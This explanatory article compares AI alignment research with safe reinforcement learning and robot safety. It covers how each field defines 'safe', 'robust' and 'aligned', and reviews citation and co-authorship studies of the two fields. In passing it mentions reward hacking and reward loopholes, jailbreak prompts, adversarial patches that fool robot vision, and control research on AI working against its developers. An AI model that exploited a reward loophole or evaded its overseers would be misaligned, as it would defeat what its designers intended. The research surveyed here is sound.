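# The separation between AI alignment and safety research in reinforcement learning and robotics

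## Two research fields that both call their work safety

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers, users or society intend. Safe reinforcement learning, or safe RL, is research on systems that learn by trial and reward and must stay within stated limits, in training or in use. It has close ties to robotics and to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. Researchers in both fields say they work on safety, but they mostly publish in different venues, cite different papers and draw on different funders. When they do read each other's work, they often misunderstand a word that the two fields use differently.

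Francis Rhys Ward, who has worked in both fields, compared them in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). Ward wrote that safety engineers have long assured real autonomous systems, from assistive flight technology to, more recently, machines with learned components. They write down safety requirements, then use tests, verification and expert knowledge to produce evidence that the system meets them. Ward cited such work at York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and an institute at Johns Hopkins University. The other community is younger and studies the consequences of AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Ward placed it at DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Its classic work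 was on decision theory and game theory. More recent work examines existing techniques for what they might reveal about later systems.

Safe RL is closer to safety engineering, though the two are not quite the same. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) write that uses such as driving and robotics create the demand for safe RL. They add that the field is still young, unlike safe control, which has a long history. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) illustrates what safety means for such systems with ovens that do not burn down the house and aircraft that do not collide.

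The fields also differ in what they would count as success. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an overview of AI safety that control theory has helped engineers build aircraft and cars with a validated, extremely low chance of failure, but it saw no way yet to produce similar guarantees for modern machine learning. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) asks that a safety claim come with clearly defined hazards, a statement of who or what has the authority to intervene, and evidence that covers the conditions of learning and use. Alignment researchers have a harder time defining success. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field's most ambitious branch, gives that branch's aim as preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction, or graver. Researchers can't confirm that they have achieved this by running a system many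 times and counting failures.

Only a few researchers work in both fields. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes what AI safety and control systems safety could learn from each other.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a robot arm clears dishes from a table while a person finishes lunch there. The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the arm's position and speed and the positions of the dishes and the person's hands. An *action* is one command to the motors. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, usually with some randomness, since a plate may slip or the person may move a hand. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and learning changes this rule. The *reward* is a number the system receives after each step, such as 1 for every dish that reaches the tray.

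*Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that improve a policy by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. The usual target is the expected *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dish that reaches the tray ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 times as much as one that reaches it now. Because nobody programs the movements, the system has to explore by taking actions whose results it doesn't yet know, and some of those actions are unsafe near a person.

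Rewards are often hard to write. "One point per dish" is easy, but "clear the table the way a considerate waiter would" has no obvious formula. In *learning from human feedback*, people look at pairs of behaviours and pick the better one. Engineers fit a model to those choices and use its scores as the reward. This is a common way to train language models, and the terms of reinforcement learning apply to them too: the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of a word, and the policy is the language model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners that are penalised for drifting from a base policy, a model that only predicts text. They raise a typical alignment worry, that if the reward departs even rarely from what the designers value, the resulting behaviour can be very bad.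 They show cases in which the penalty does not reliably prevent this.

A *language-model agent* is a language model inside a program that acts on the model's output. The program might open a file, run code or send a message, then feed the result back to the model as text. Such an agent has states, actions and dynamics in much the same sense as a robot arm does, which is one reason to expect each field's research to be relevant to the other.

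### What "safe" means within reinforcement learning

Even within reinforcement learning, "safety" has more than one meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which later writers often cite, defines safe RL as learning policies that maximize the expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning and/or deployment. Each "and/or" allows three readings, so the definition covers nine different kinds of work. These include methods that only perform tolerably after training and methods that never break a constraint, even at the start of learning. The breadth was deliberate, since García and Fernández were trying to organize a literature in which, as they warn, safety need not refer to anything physical.

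"A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning" (García and Fernández, 2015) sorts methods by what they change. Some change the goal of learning, by maximizing the worst outcome instead of the average, subtracting a penalty for risk, or maximizing return while keeping another expected quantity within a bound. The Safety Gym benchmark later used this last approach, known as constrained RL. Other methods keep the goal but change how the system explores, for instance by letting a teacher step in or by starting from human demonstrations.

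These choices can change which policy is judged better. García and Fernández reproduce a small example by Heger with two policies. One earns 311 on average and the other 310, and both later receive the same additional reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first. But the first can earn as little as 44, while the second always earns 310, so anyone concerned with worst cases would pick the second.

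Worst-case criteria do not work for every problem either. In a grid world by Geibel and Wysotzki, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 everywhere else, and error squares end the episode. On 21 percent of moves, the agent goes in a direction it did not choose. Every policy has the same worst outcome, so the worst-case criterion cannot separate a careful policy from a reckless one. Variance also fails to separate them, because a policy that heads for the error squares as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals. García and Fernández concluded that a common benchmark is hard to build because the approaches have different safety objectives and so yield different "safe" policies.

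Things had not tidied themselves up by the time of Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. They searched for work from 2017 to 2022, found 418 papers, kept 72 and could find no general definition of risk among them. The dangers in this literature include falling into a hole, crashing a car through imprecise steering and losing profit on a stock. Scott Niekum, a roboticist then at the University of Texas at Austin, put the problem on a single slide. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, lists five things that a "safe" learning agent might be:

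- a car that provably never crashes, if some model of the world holds;
- a trading system with a bound on its likely losses;
- an image classifier that resists adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool it;
- an advertising policy that improves at every update, with high probability;
- a walking robot that tries new gaits without falling over.

The advertising policy is the odd one, since nobody is in danger. It also explains an episode of real confusion.

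### The paper that used the word 34 times

A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, found a paper called "Safe Policy Learning from Observations" through a newsletter. The contributor counted 34 uses of "safe" or "safety" but could not tell what the word meant there or why it was the right one. The paper's introduction acknowledged that the term was ambiguous, since safety could be absolute, as in a worst-case criterion, or relative to a baseline policy. After consulting García and Fernández, the contributor came to think that safety here meant what it means in factories and on streets, which is not injuring or killing anyone. The contributor described the underlying concerns as familiar ones under another name, all cases of optimizing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what people care about, and found no mention of existential risk.

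That reading was reasonable but mostly wrong for this paper. Its later version, retitled *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, 2018), defines a safe update in a parenthesis as one with lower regret than the policy that produced the data. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The paper mentions autonomous cars as a motivation, but the harm in its experiments is a worse score in Atari games, including Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The experiments use roughly a thousand recorded human episodes per game.

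The idea itself is statistical. Call the old policy $\beta$ and the new one $\pi$. If the old policy rarely took some action, the data contain few examples of it, and the estimate of its value is poor. Sarafian and colleagues show that the variance of the potential loss from switching policies grows with

$$\frac{(\beta(a|s)-\pi(a|s))^2}{\beta(a|s)}$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$ are the probabilities of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the old policy took an action 1 percent of the time and the new one would take it 50 percent of the time. The term is then about 24. Their remedy allows each probability to change only by a limited factor. With a cap of 1.5, the action goes from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, and the term falls to 0.0025. Nothing in this calculation knows what a collision is.

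*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) also uses "safe" in this way. In the paper, "safe policy improvement" is the problem of using a fixed set of data to train a policy that performs at least as well as the baseline policy that collected it. Where the data are too sparse, the paper's method falls back on the baseline. Specialists in learning from fixed data would have recognized this meaning immediately.

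The post gives a candid view from the alignment side, but it is one reader's reaction to one paper, so it cannot measure how far apart the fields are. Its writer admitted to living in a bubble and often forgetting that many more people work on everyday safety than on existential safety. The writer also wondered, without reaching an answer, whether the everyday work makes concern about extinction more respectable or hides how little anyone is doing about it.

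### One robot, four judgments

Two things could happen in the earlier example of the arm and the person at lunch. The person reaches across for the salt, and the arm brakes, but its gripper brushes the person's forearm at low speed. A moment later, the arm takes away a glass of water that the person had not finished.

A control theorist starts from the *failure set*, the states that the designer has declared unacceptable. Suppose these include all contact with the person. The *safe set* then consists of the states from which some course of action avoids contact for all future time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the strictest notion of safety as the requirement that the state never leave such a set. One way to enforce this is a safety filter, which checks each action before the motors receive it. The brush was a failure by this standard, however gentle it was. If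 the arm had passed two centimetres from the hand and had always been able to stop in time, it would have been safe, even if the person was frightened. "Robust" means that the guarantee holds despite errors in the model and outside disturbances, such as a plate heavier than the designer assumed.

Control theory does not count removing the glass of water too early as a failure unless someone adds it to the failure set. The proposal to bring the two subjects together is recent. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment needs formal control theory.

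A roboticist may well say the same brush was fine. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of robot safety into three overlapping concerns. Functional safety covers component failures, which here would mean a broken sensor or brake. Physical safety became a concern when robots began sharing workspaces with people. Its standards list how much force and pressure a human body can take, and contact below those limits is acceptable. Behavioral safety, the newest concern, covers unsafe decisions in an open world by a robot whose parts all work. The paper also distinguishes robustness, which concerns what happens before a failure, from recoverability, which concerns what the machine can do afterwards and matters more when an action cannot be undone. The glass falls under alignment, which the paper defines as coherence between the system's behaviour and human intent,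 including intent over a long task.

An alignment researcher would be most interested in the glass. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* describes an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity, so whether a system is aligned depends on whose values are meant. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "alignment" can mean alignment with a specific user or with the broader values of a society. If the restaurant's manager wants tables free by two o'clock, the arm was aligned with the manager and misaligned with the diner. Safety is a separate matter. *Safe AI and moral AI* calls a system safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people and, above all, is unlikely to cause extinction or another large catastrophe. It treats this as conceptually independent of whether the system's behaviour is moral. A table-clearing arm meets the catastrophe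 condition almost whatever it does. CSET's overview calls a system "robust" if it keeps within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. For the arm, that could be a table with lit candles on it.

Specialists in adversarial machine learning study how to fool learned models and how to prevent it. They would want to test whether something stuck on the glass could fool the arm. Feng and colleagues describe printed patches and projected light that make a vision system detect obstacles that are not there or miss ones that are. To this group, a safe and robust system is one that keeps giving the right answer under such interference. DeepMind's *Robust and verified AI* makes this idea precise. It defines a specification as a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, for example that no small change of pixels may turn "hand" into "cup", and adversarial testing as the search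 for a counterexample. The arm could pass every such test, recognize the glass correctly, and still take it. In work on attacks against language models, "aligned" often means trained to withhold harmful text, and a jailbreak is a prompt built to get around that training. Feng and colleagues object that such training is not enough for a robot, since an instruction with no harmful words in it can still lead to a dangerous movement.

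| | Safe | Robust | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control theory** | The state never leaves a safe set: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Safety holds despite model error or disturbances: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Not a standard term; *Out of Control* makes the case for linking the subjects |
| **Robotics** | Parts work, contact stays within bodily limits, decisions are not hazardous: Feng and colleagues | Withstands trouble before a failure, as opposed to recovering after one: Feng and colleagues | Behaviour coheres with human intent, also over long tasks: Feng and colleagues |
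| **Alignment** | No undue harm to people, above all no catastrophe: *Safe AI and moral AI* | Stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings: CSET | Behaves according to a particular entity's values: *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* |
| **Adversarial machine learning** | Resists poisoned data and adversarial examples: Niekum | No input violates the required relation between inputs and outputs: DeepMind | Filters out harmful text: Feng and colleagues |

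The table gives one representative meaning per cell, although usage also varies within each row. The disagreement over the brush on the forearm still matters, because two competent engineers could certify the same arm by opposite standards, and neither certificate would cover the water.

### Whether alignment is part of safety at all

Some safety engineers think the problem is more than a difference in vocabulary. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that alignment is not a kind of safety. In systems engineering, a requirement states what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent. Human values are one sort of intent, so "value alignment" is one sort of requirement. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its makers intended.

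Khlaaf illustrates this with a self-driving car. The system requirement is to get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could do what its passenger wants and still cause a crash. On this view, treating "it does what we intended" as a safety measure lets developers avoid asking who could get hurt.

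The point about engineering practice is sound, since a table robot whose arm perfectly obeys a hurried manager is a hazard to diners. But an alignment researcher can reply that people write safety requirements too. This one protects road users at legal speeds, so it doesn't cover a speeding motorcyclist. That gap between the rule and what people want from it is misspecification, which is what alignment research studies. Khlaaf would answer that the purpose of a risk assessment is to find such gaps, and that engineers must carry one out however good the system's intent.

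How far that answer applies depends on the system. A risk assessment needs stated operating conditions, meaning the situations in which the safety claim is supposed to hold. Khlaaf concedes that nobody had defined these for general-purpose models, and that this made evaluating their safety intractable because they have so many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes defining them. That would take about a week for a robot arm in one restaurant, but it is much less clear that the list could ever be finished for an agent that takes any instruction from anybody.

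*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the complaint to politics. It argues that talk of alignment and speculative capabilities has separated the word "safety" from safety-critical engineering, so that politicians can dismiss safety as "hand-wringing" while calling for reliable power plants, which depend on that engineering. Its evidence on this point is the rhetoric of one speech, which is weak support for a causal claim. Other writers define safety more broadly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty in inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions, and lists safe exploration, ethical alignment and threats to human existence among its concerns. This definition makes alignment part of safety, which Khlaaf explicitly says it should not be.

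### Specification, robustness and assurance

The best-known attempt at a shared vocabulary came from the alignment side and developed in steps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and sorted five research problems by cause. In two of them, the objective is wrong, so the system damages things its reward does not mention or exploits a loophole in the reward. In the third, the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often. In the last two, the harm comes from the learning process, either because conditions differ from those in training or because the system explores dangerously, a problem that safe RL researchers would have recognized as their own topic.

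A year later, Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) turned part of this into a test. Their *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a set of small simulated environments, each with a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. If the two functions differ, the problem is one of specification. If they are the same and the agent still does badly, the problem is one of robustness. Suppose the robot arm's reward is one point per dish on the tray, and the hidden function also subtracts points for a dish still in use. Taking a glass that someone is still using is then a specification problem. If the reward already penalizes breakage and the arm drops a plate because the table is wet, that is a robustness problem.

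In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind added *assurance* to *specification* and *robustness*, and offered the three terms as a framework for all of technical AI safety. Vika (2018) announced their post in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* and quoted its aim of covering "a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation". In York's account, specification includes the alignment problem, robustness concerns how a system copes with perturbations in its operating environment, and assurance is the monitoring and control of systems in operation.

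The division placed both fields in one framework and let people say that a system can do very well on one kind of safety and very badly on another. Much of safe RL falls under robustness and much of alignment under specification, which roughly matches how researchers in each field see their work. Ward, at York, welcomed the division as a step towards applying safety engineering to more powerful AI, but noted that the categories overlap.

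Specification, robustness and assurance overlap most where the two fields would need to meet. For example, a robot arm might have a rule that it must never press on a person harder than some limit. Choosing the limit is specification, keeping to it with a worn brake is robustness, and checking afterwards that the arm kept to it is assurance. A typical safe RL paper takes the limit as given and works on robustness and assurance, while an alignment researcher wants to know where the limit came from. The framework describes this difference but doesn't include guidance for either field on how to address it.

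Two of the three terms, "assurance" and "specification", also have different meanings in different sources. York's gloss defines assurance as monitoring and controlling a running system. CSET uses the same three categories but takes assurance to mean that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. The safety engineers whom Ward describes in the same post had long used the word for evidence that a system meets its requirements. In CSET's version, specification is about matching the designer's intentions, while the DeepMind team that worked on verified networks used the word for a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs, which a network can satisfy fully even if the relation is the wrong one.

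In 2026 researchers were still asking for a shared vocabulary. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a standard taxonomy because "control", "alignment" and "trustworthiness" mean different things in different communities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides its chapter on building trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification, all terms an aircraft engineer would know. Feng and colleagues attach a measurement to each part of their definition of safety. For controllability, they count how often the system satisfies its control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep the state inside a safe region, and time how quickly the hardware interlocks respond. For alignment, they propose the rate at which the system completes tasks under "constrained, human-centric reward models". The controllability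 measures will seem natural to a control engineer, but the alignment measure is valid only if the reward model already captures what people want, an assumption that alignment researchers set out to question.

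## What citation and authorship data show about the separation

Searches found no study that counts citations between alignment and safe RL, or between alignment and robot safety. One could exist under other names, since neither field has a fixed label. The view that the two fields cite different papers is based on indirect evidence from a handful of studies. Some map AI safety research as a whole, and others measure a different split within it.

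Even general quantitative overviews of AI safety research are recent. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, noted that the field had surveys but no quantitative study of its research. They found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015 and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic.

### Where the citation links run

The closest thing to a citation study is CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). It uses the centre's Map of Science, which groups publications into clusters by the citation links between them. If alignment and safe RL were one literature, they should appear in the same clusters.

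Toner and Acharya looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a machine works out its objective, often from a person's behaviour or feedback, instead of receiving a finished reward function. They drew up search terms for each area and kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a term and at least half were AI papers. They cut these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of abstracts from each cluster. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

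Three of the eight clusters were about reward learning, and all three lay within human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of robots that work with, learn from or move near people. The largest, with 2,252 papers, was mostly about robots that learn from demonstrations. The second had 1,352 papers on human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, and the third had 435 on ways for people to teach robots. Together, the three clusters held 4,039 papers, more than a quarter of those Toner and Acharya classed as safety-related. The most cited work in these clusters was a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration. Citations therefore linked reward learning, which alignment researchers value as an answer to misspecification, most closely to robotics.

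Toner and Acharya had doubts about this apparent evidence against a separation. They called reward learning "a more awkward fit" for AI safety than the other two areas. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because of specification problems, but much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Even counting learning from demonstrations was borderline, since a robot can copy a movement without anyone learning much about what the person wanted. Two groups can also cite the same papers on inverse reinforcement learning for different purposes, which a citation map doesn't show. The map dates from before August 2021, when chatbots trained on human feedback had not yet reached the public. A newer map might well place much of the work on human feedback closer to language models than to robots.

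Toner and Acharya put a ninth cluster in an appendix. It held 1,268 papers and books on AI risk and the future of AI. The most cited was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, followed by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. *Concrete Problems* covers safe exploration and was written to turn philosophical worries into technical work, but the map placed it among books about the future rather than papers on robots that learn. This is the best hint of a separation in the citation data, although it concerns only one paper, and a paper in one cluster can still have many links to other clusters.

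No cluster on safe RL or control theory reached the shortlist of 13, although the search terms for robustness included "safe exploration", "safety margin", "graceful degradation" and three spellings of "failsafe". Research on adversarial examples dominated the results, with 4,406 papers in a single cluster.

Some possible reasons for this have nothing to do with a separation. Safe RL papers may be scattered through clusters about reinforcement learning in general, as Toner and Acharya suggest of some reward-learning papers. A cluster of control theory papers could also have failed the requirement that half its papers be about AI, even if many of them dealt with safety. The search terms came from documents written by or for people who worry about advanced AI: DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance, a fellowship description by the funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature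 review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. A control engineer who proves that a system's state never leaves a set may never use the term "safe exploration". Still, the result shows that someone searching for AI safety research in 2021 with the alignment side's vocabulary would not have found a body of safe RL work. How often the two sides cited each other remains unknown.

### What counts as a safety paper

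Most of the other studies count papers, and the count depends heavily on the definition of an AI safety paper. For example, a hypothetical paper about a filter that stops the table-clearing robot arm from touching a diner might count under one definition but not another.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, would probably count work on controlling a robot arm that works with people as AI safety research. ETO's definition covers research that helps AI systems do what they are for, with few adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. Its list of included topics names both the monitoring and control of AI systems and research on AI that can interact with humans. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or around 2 percent of all AI research. In later ETO figures, for 2019 to 2024, the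 ten companies with the most articles include Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm, with 93. The top ten organizations include the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Technical University of Munich. A list of alignment groups would look different, which suggests that ETO's count includes a good deal of engineering research.

The count is rough, however. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as keyword matches, kept those that were right at least 74 percent of the time, and trained a classifier on their output. ETO warns that the classifier produces false positives. The count may also miss some safe RL papers because, under one of the guidelines, an article is less likely to qualify if its main evidence of value is better benchmark scores, which many papers on learning algorithms rely on.

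Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition of safety: aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose it because AI companies use it to decide which risks oblige them to act. The study covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Robustness work on "narrow or deployed models" was classed under reliability. Silva and Oduro wanted to find out whether safety research under their definition addresses harm to Black people, and found that it hardly does.

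After a second check, 2,182 papers remained in the safety class, spread over 19 topics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training made up 72 percent of the papers. None of the 19 topics is safe RL. One topic, with two papers, is called "control", but it is unrelated to control theory and usually means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if the system is working against its developers. The robot arm paper would most likely be classed as reliability, or as general machine learning if its abstract focused on the learning algorithm. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, the same technique, adversarial robustness, counts as reliability when the model is a narrow vision system and as safety when it is a language model or an agent.

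The safety papers also use different evidence from safety engineering. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8 percent of the papers relied on automated metrics and only 0.8 percent drew on deployed systems. The engineers Ward described at York work mostly with evidence about a particular system in its operating conditions.

It is possible to see the definition at work on one set of papers, because Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier study of overlapping conferences. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had sorted papers into safety and ethics using a broader idea of safety that takes in robustness, uncertainty and verification. The comparison matched 4,317 papers by title:

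| Label in Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Ethics in Silva and Oduro | Safety in Silva and Oduro | Reliability in Silva and Oduro | General machine learning in Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics research, but much less on which count as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that one study classified as safety, the other gave only about 510 the same label and classified around 600 as general machine learning. Silva and Oduro explain that these 600 papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as the example. "Conservative" methods typically keep a new policy close to what the data support, as in the Atari experiments. So a classifier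 built around the risks of advanced AI excludes some reinforcement learning papers from "safety". Nobody has published how many of the 600 were about reinforcement learning or robots.

Safe RL becomes central when papers are collected differently. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 papers and mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts. The terms formed four groups: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe RL, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. The safe RL group was about keeping agents within constraints in uncertain environments, with much attention to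 stability and convergence.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this to support the view that AI safety continues older engineering practice, and they note that the safe RL group mirrors control theory. That seems right as a description of the topics, but the map is equally compatible with a separation. Safe RL forms its own group, whose words tend to occur together and less often with the words people use for trust, accountability and social harm. Two papers can also share the word "constraint" even if their authors don't know of each other.

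Classic alignment theory, by contrast, is nearly absent from this collection. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk they address, and "undesirable behavior" was the rarest of eight types. The papers they chose to represent it are about agents that accept correction and agents that can rewrite their own code. One reason is the choice of databases. The review leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call central platforms for certain communities, and it includes preprints only where references led to them. This method makes alignment research hard to see, as Silva and Oduro's does for safe RL.

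The studies' percentages are not directly comparable because each uses a different denominator. Toner and Acharya put safety at less than 1 percent of AI research, and ETO puts it at about 2 percent. Silva and Oduro define safety more narrowly than ETO but get higher figures, 3.1 percent over six years and 6.4 percent for 2025 alone, because their total covers only ten prominent conferences rather than the world's AI literature.

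### Who writes with whom

Co-authorship is easier to interpret than a label, since two people who write a paper together have certainly been in contact. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Each pair of authors on a paper gets a link of strength

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

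where $n$ is the number of authors. A paper by two people creates a link of 1, and a paper by ten people creates links of about 0.33, so that long author lists don't swamp the map.

*What holds AI safety together?* reports that over 95 percent of AI safety authors belong to one connected network. People who move between employers connect much of this network. Fewer than 10 percent of authors had several affiliations, but they made up over 60 percent of the top quarter ranked by how often they lay on the shortest paths between others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below elite universities in centrality. Its student authors concluded that AI safety is less like a unified field than a trading zone, where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge and money.

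We can learn little about robotics from these data because the students chose papers to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. They started from landmark papers, followed social media and the alignment forums, and checked the result against four expert reading lists, including one from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the best-of list on LessWrong. A control theorist whom alignment researchers never read had almost no chance of being included. The papers also average at least nine authors, which makes a connected network easy to produce, since one person with two papers joins two large groups. Commenters on *What holds AI safety together?* asked for a much larger collection, and the students agreed that this would be an important check. They also hoped to add another research area for comparison. If they chose safe RL, the result would be close to the missing study.

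Roytburg and Miller measured a different separation, between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers about other topics, which left 6,442. From these they built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the papers. Their main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5 percent for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent for those involving an ethics researcher.

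It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, but the arithmetic works. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 cross over. The 17 count against each side's own rate but only once in the total:

$$\frac{47}{47+17} \approx 73\%, \qquad \frac{36}{36+17} \approx 68\%, \qquad \frac{47+36}{100} = 83\%$$

If researchers had chosen collaborators without regard to side, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one side. The actual share was much higher. Roytburg and Miller confirmed that the excess was not due to chance by randomly shuffling the labels and by rewiring the network while keeping each author's number of links the same.

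Their other results are weaker than they look. They stress that contact between the sides depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths across the divide. But with randomly shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9 percent, so most of the concentration comes from having a few prolific authors and would appear under almost any division. They also found that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance, but for pairs of ethics researchers the figure was even lower, at 15.0 percent. And 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both lists in their papers. The three percentages above don't include a mixed group, so the calculation seems either to leave these people out or to assign each of them to a side. Since they are about half of all the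 authors, that choice could affect the results a lot.

The 83.1 percent figure can't measure the separation between alignment and robotics. None of the 12 venues specializes in robotics or control theory. The keywords include "corrigibility", "reward hacking" and "formal verification" but neither "safe reinforcement learning" nor "safe exploration", although Roytburg and Miller list safe exploration among the founding problems of the field. They also instructed the language model to exclude papers that merely apply AI to another domain, and that rule could easily exclude a paper on the robot arm.

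### What a direct count would need

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) offers a workable template for the missing study. It measures citations among three neighbouring groups of researchers, who all build tools for scoring the output of AI systems. One group builds reward models for training, another builds evaluation metrics, and the third uses language models as judges. The study identifies a cited paper's field by words in its title or abstract: "metric" for evaluation; "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models; and "judge" for the last group. Papers on reward models cited mostly each other and machine learning venues, while papers on metrics cited more evenly across fields. This pattern was stable from year to year, and the study concludes that the three fields are largely separate.

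Alignment and safe RL would be harder to tell apart this way. Papers in both fields constantly use "reward", "policy" and "safety", and "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. "Control barrier function" and "reward hacking" are reliable signals, but each would identify only a small part of its field. A better count would combine such terms with venues, and would have to include the robotics and control conferences that Roytburg and Miller left out, as did Silva and Oduro.

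A citation study would also need a baseline. Suppose 2 percent of the citations in alignment papers went to safe RL. That would be a sign of neglect if safe RL made up 10 percent of the relevant literature, but a sign of no separation if it made up 2 percent. Roytburg and Miller address this problem for co-authorship by comparing against shuffled labels, and a similar comparison is possible for citations.

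Citations are harder to interpret than shared bylines. *What holds AI safety together?* considered using them but decided against it, partly for this reason and partly because it found no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. One commenter said about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A safe RL paper that cites it in the opening sentence, to show that the topic matters, would count as a link between the fields even if nothing else in the paper depended on it.

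Other contacts between the fields would not appear in the data. The Alignment Forum contributor who consulted García and Fernández published the result as a forum post, which databases such as Scopus and Web of Science do not index.

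## Safety Gym: safety as a limit on accumulated cost

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without doing serious damage. Safe RL researchers had worked on it for years when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made it one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, calling it arguably the most studied of the five. When only a few things can go wrong and designers know all of them, they can write a rule that overrides the agent's policy in each case. For example, they can program a learning robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, whatever its policy proposes. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could write such overrides for every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

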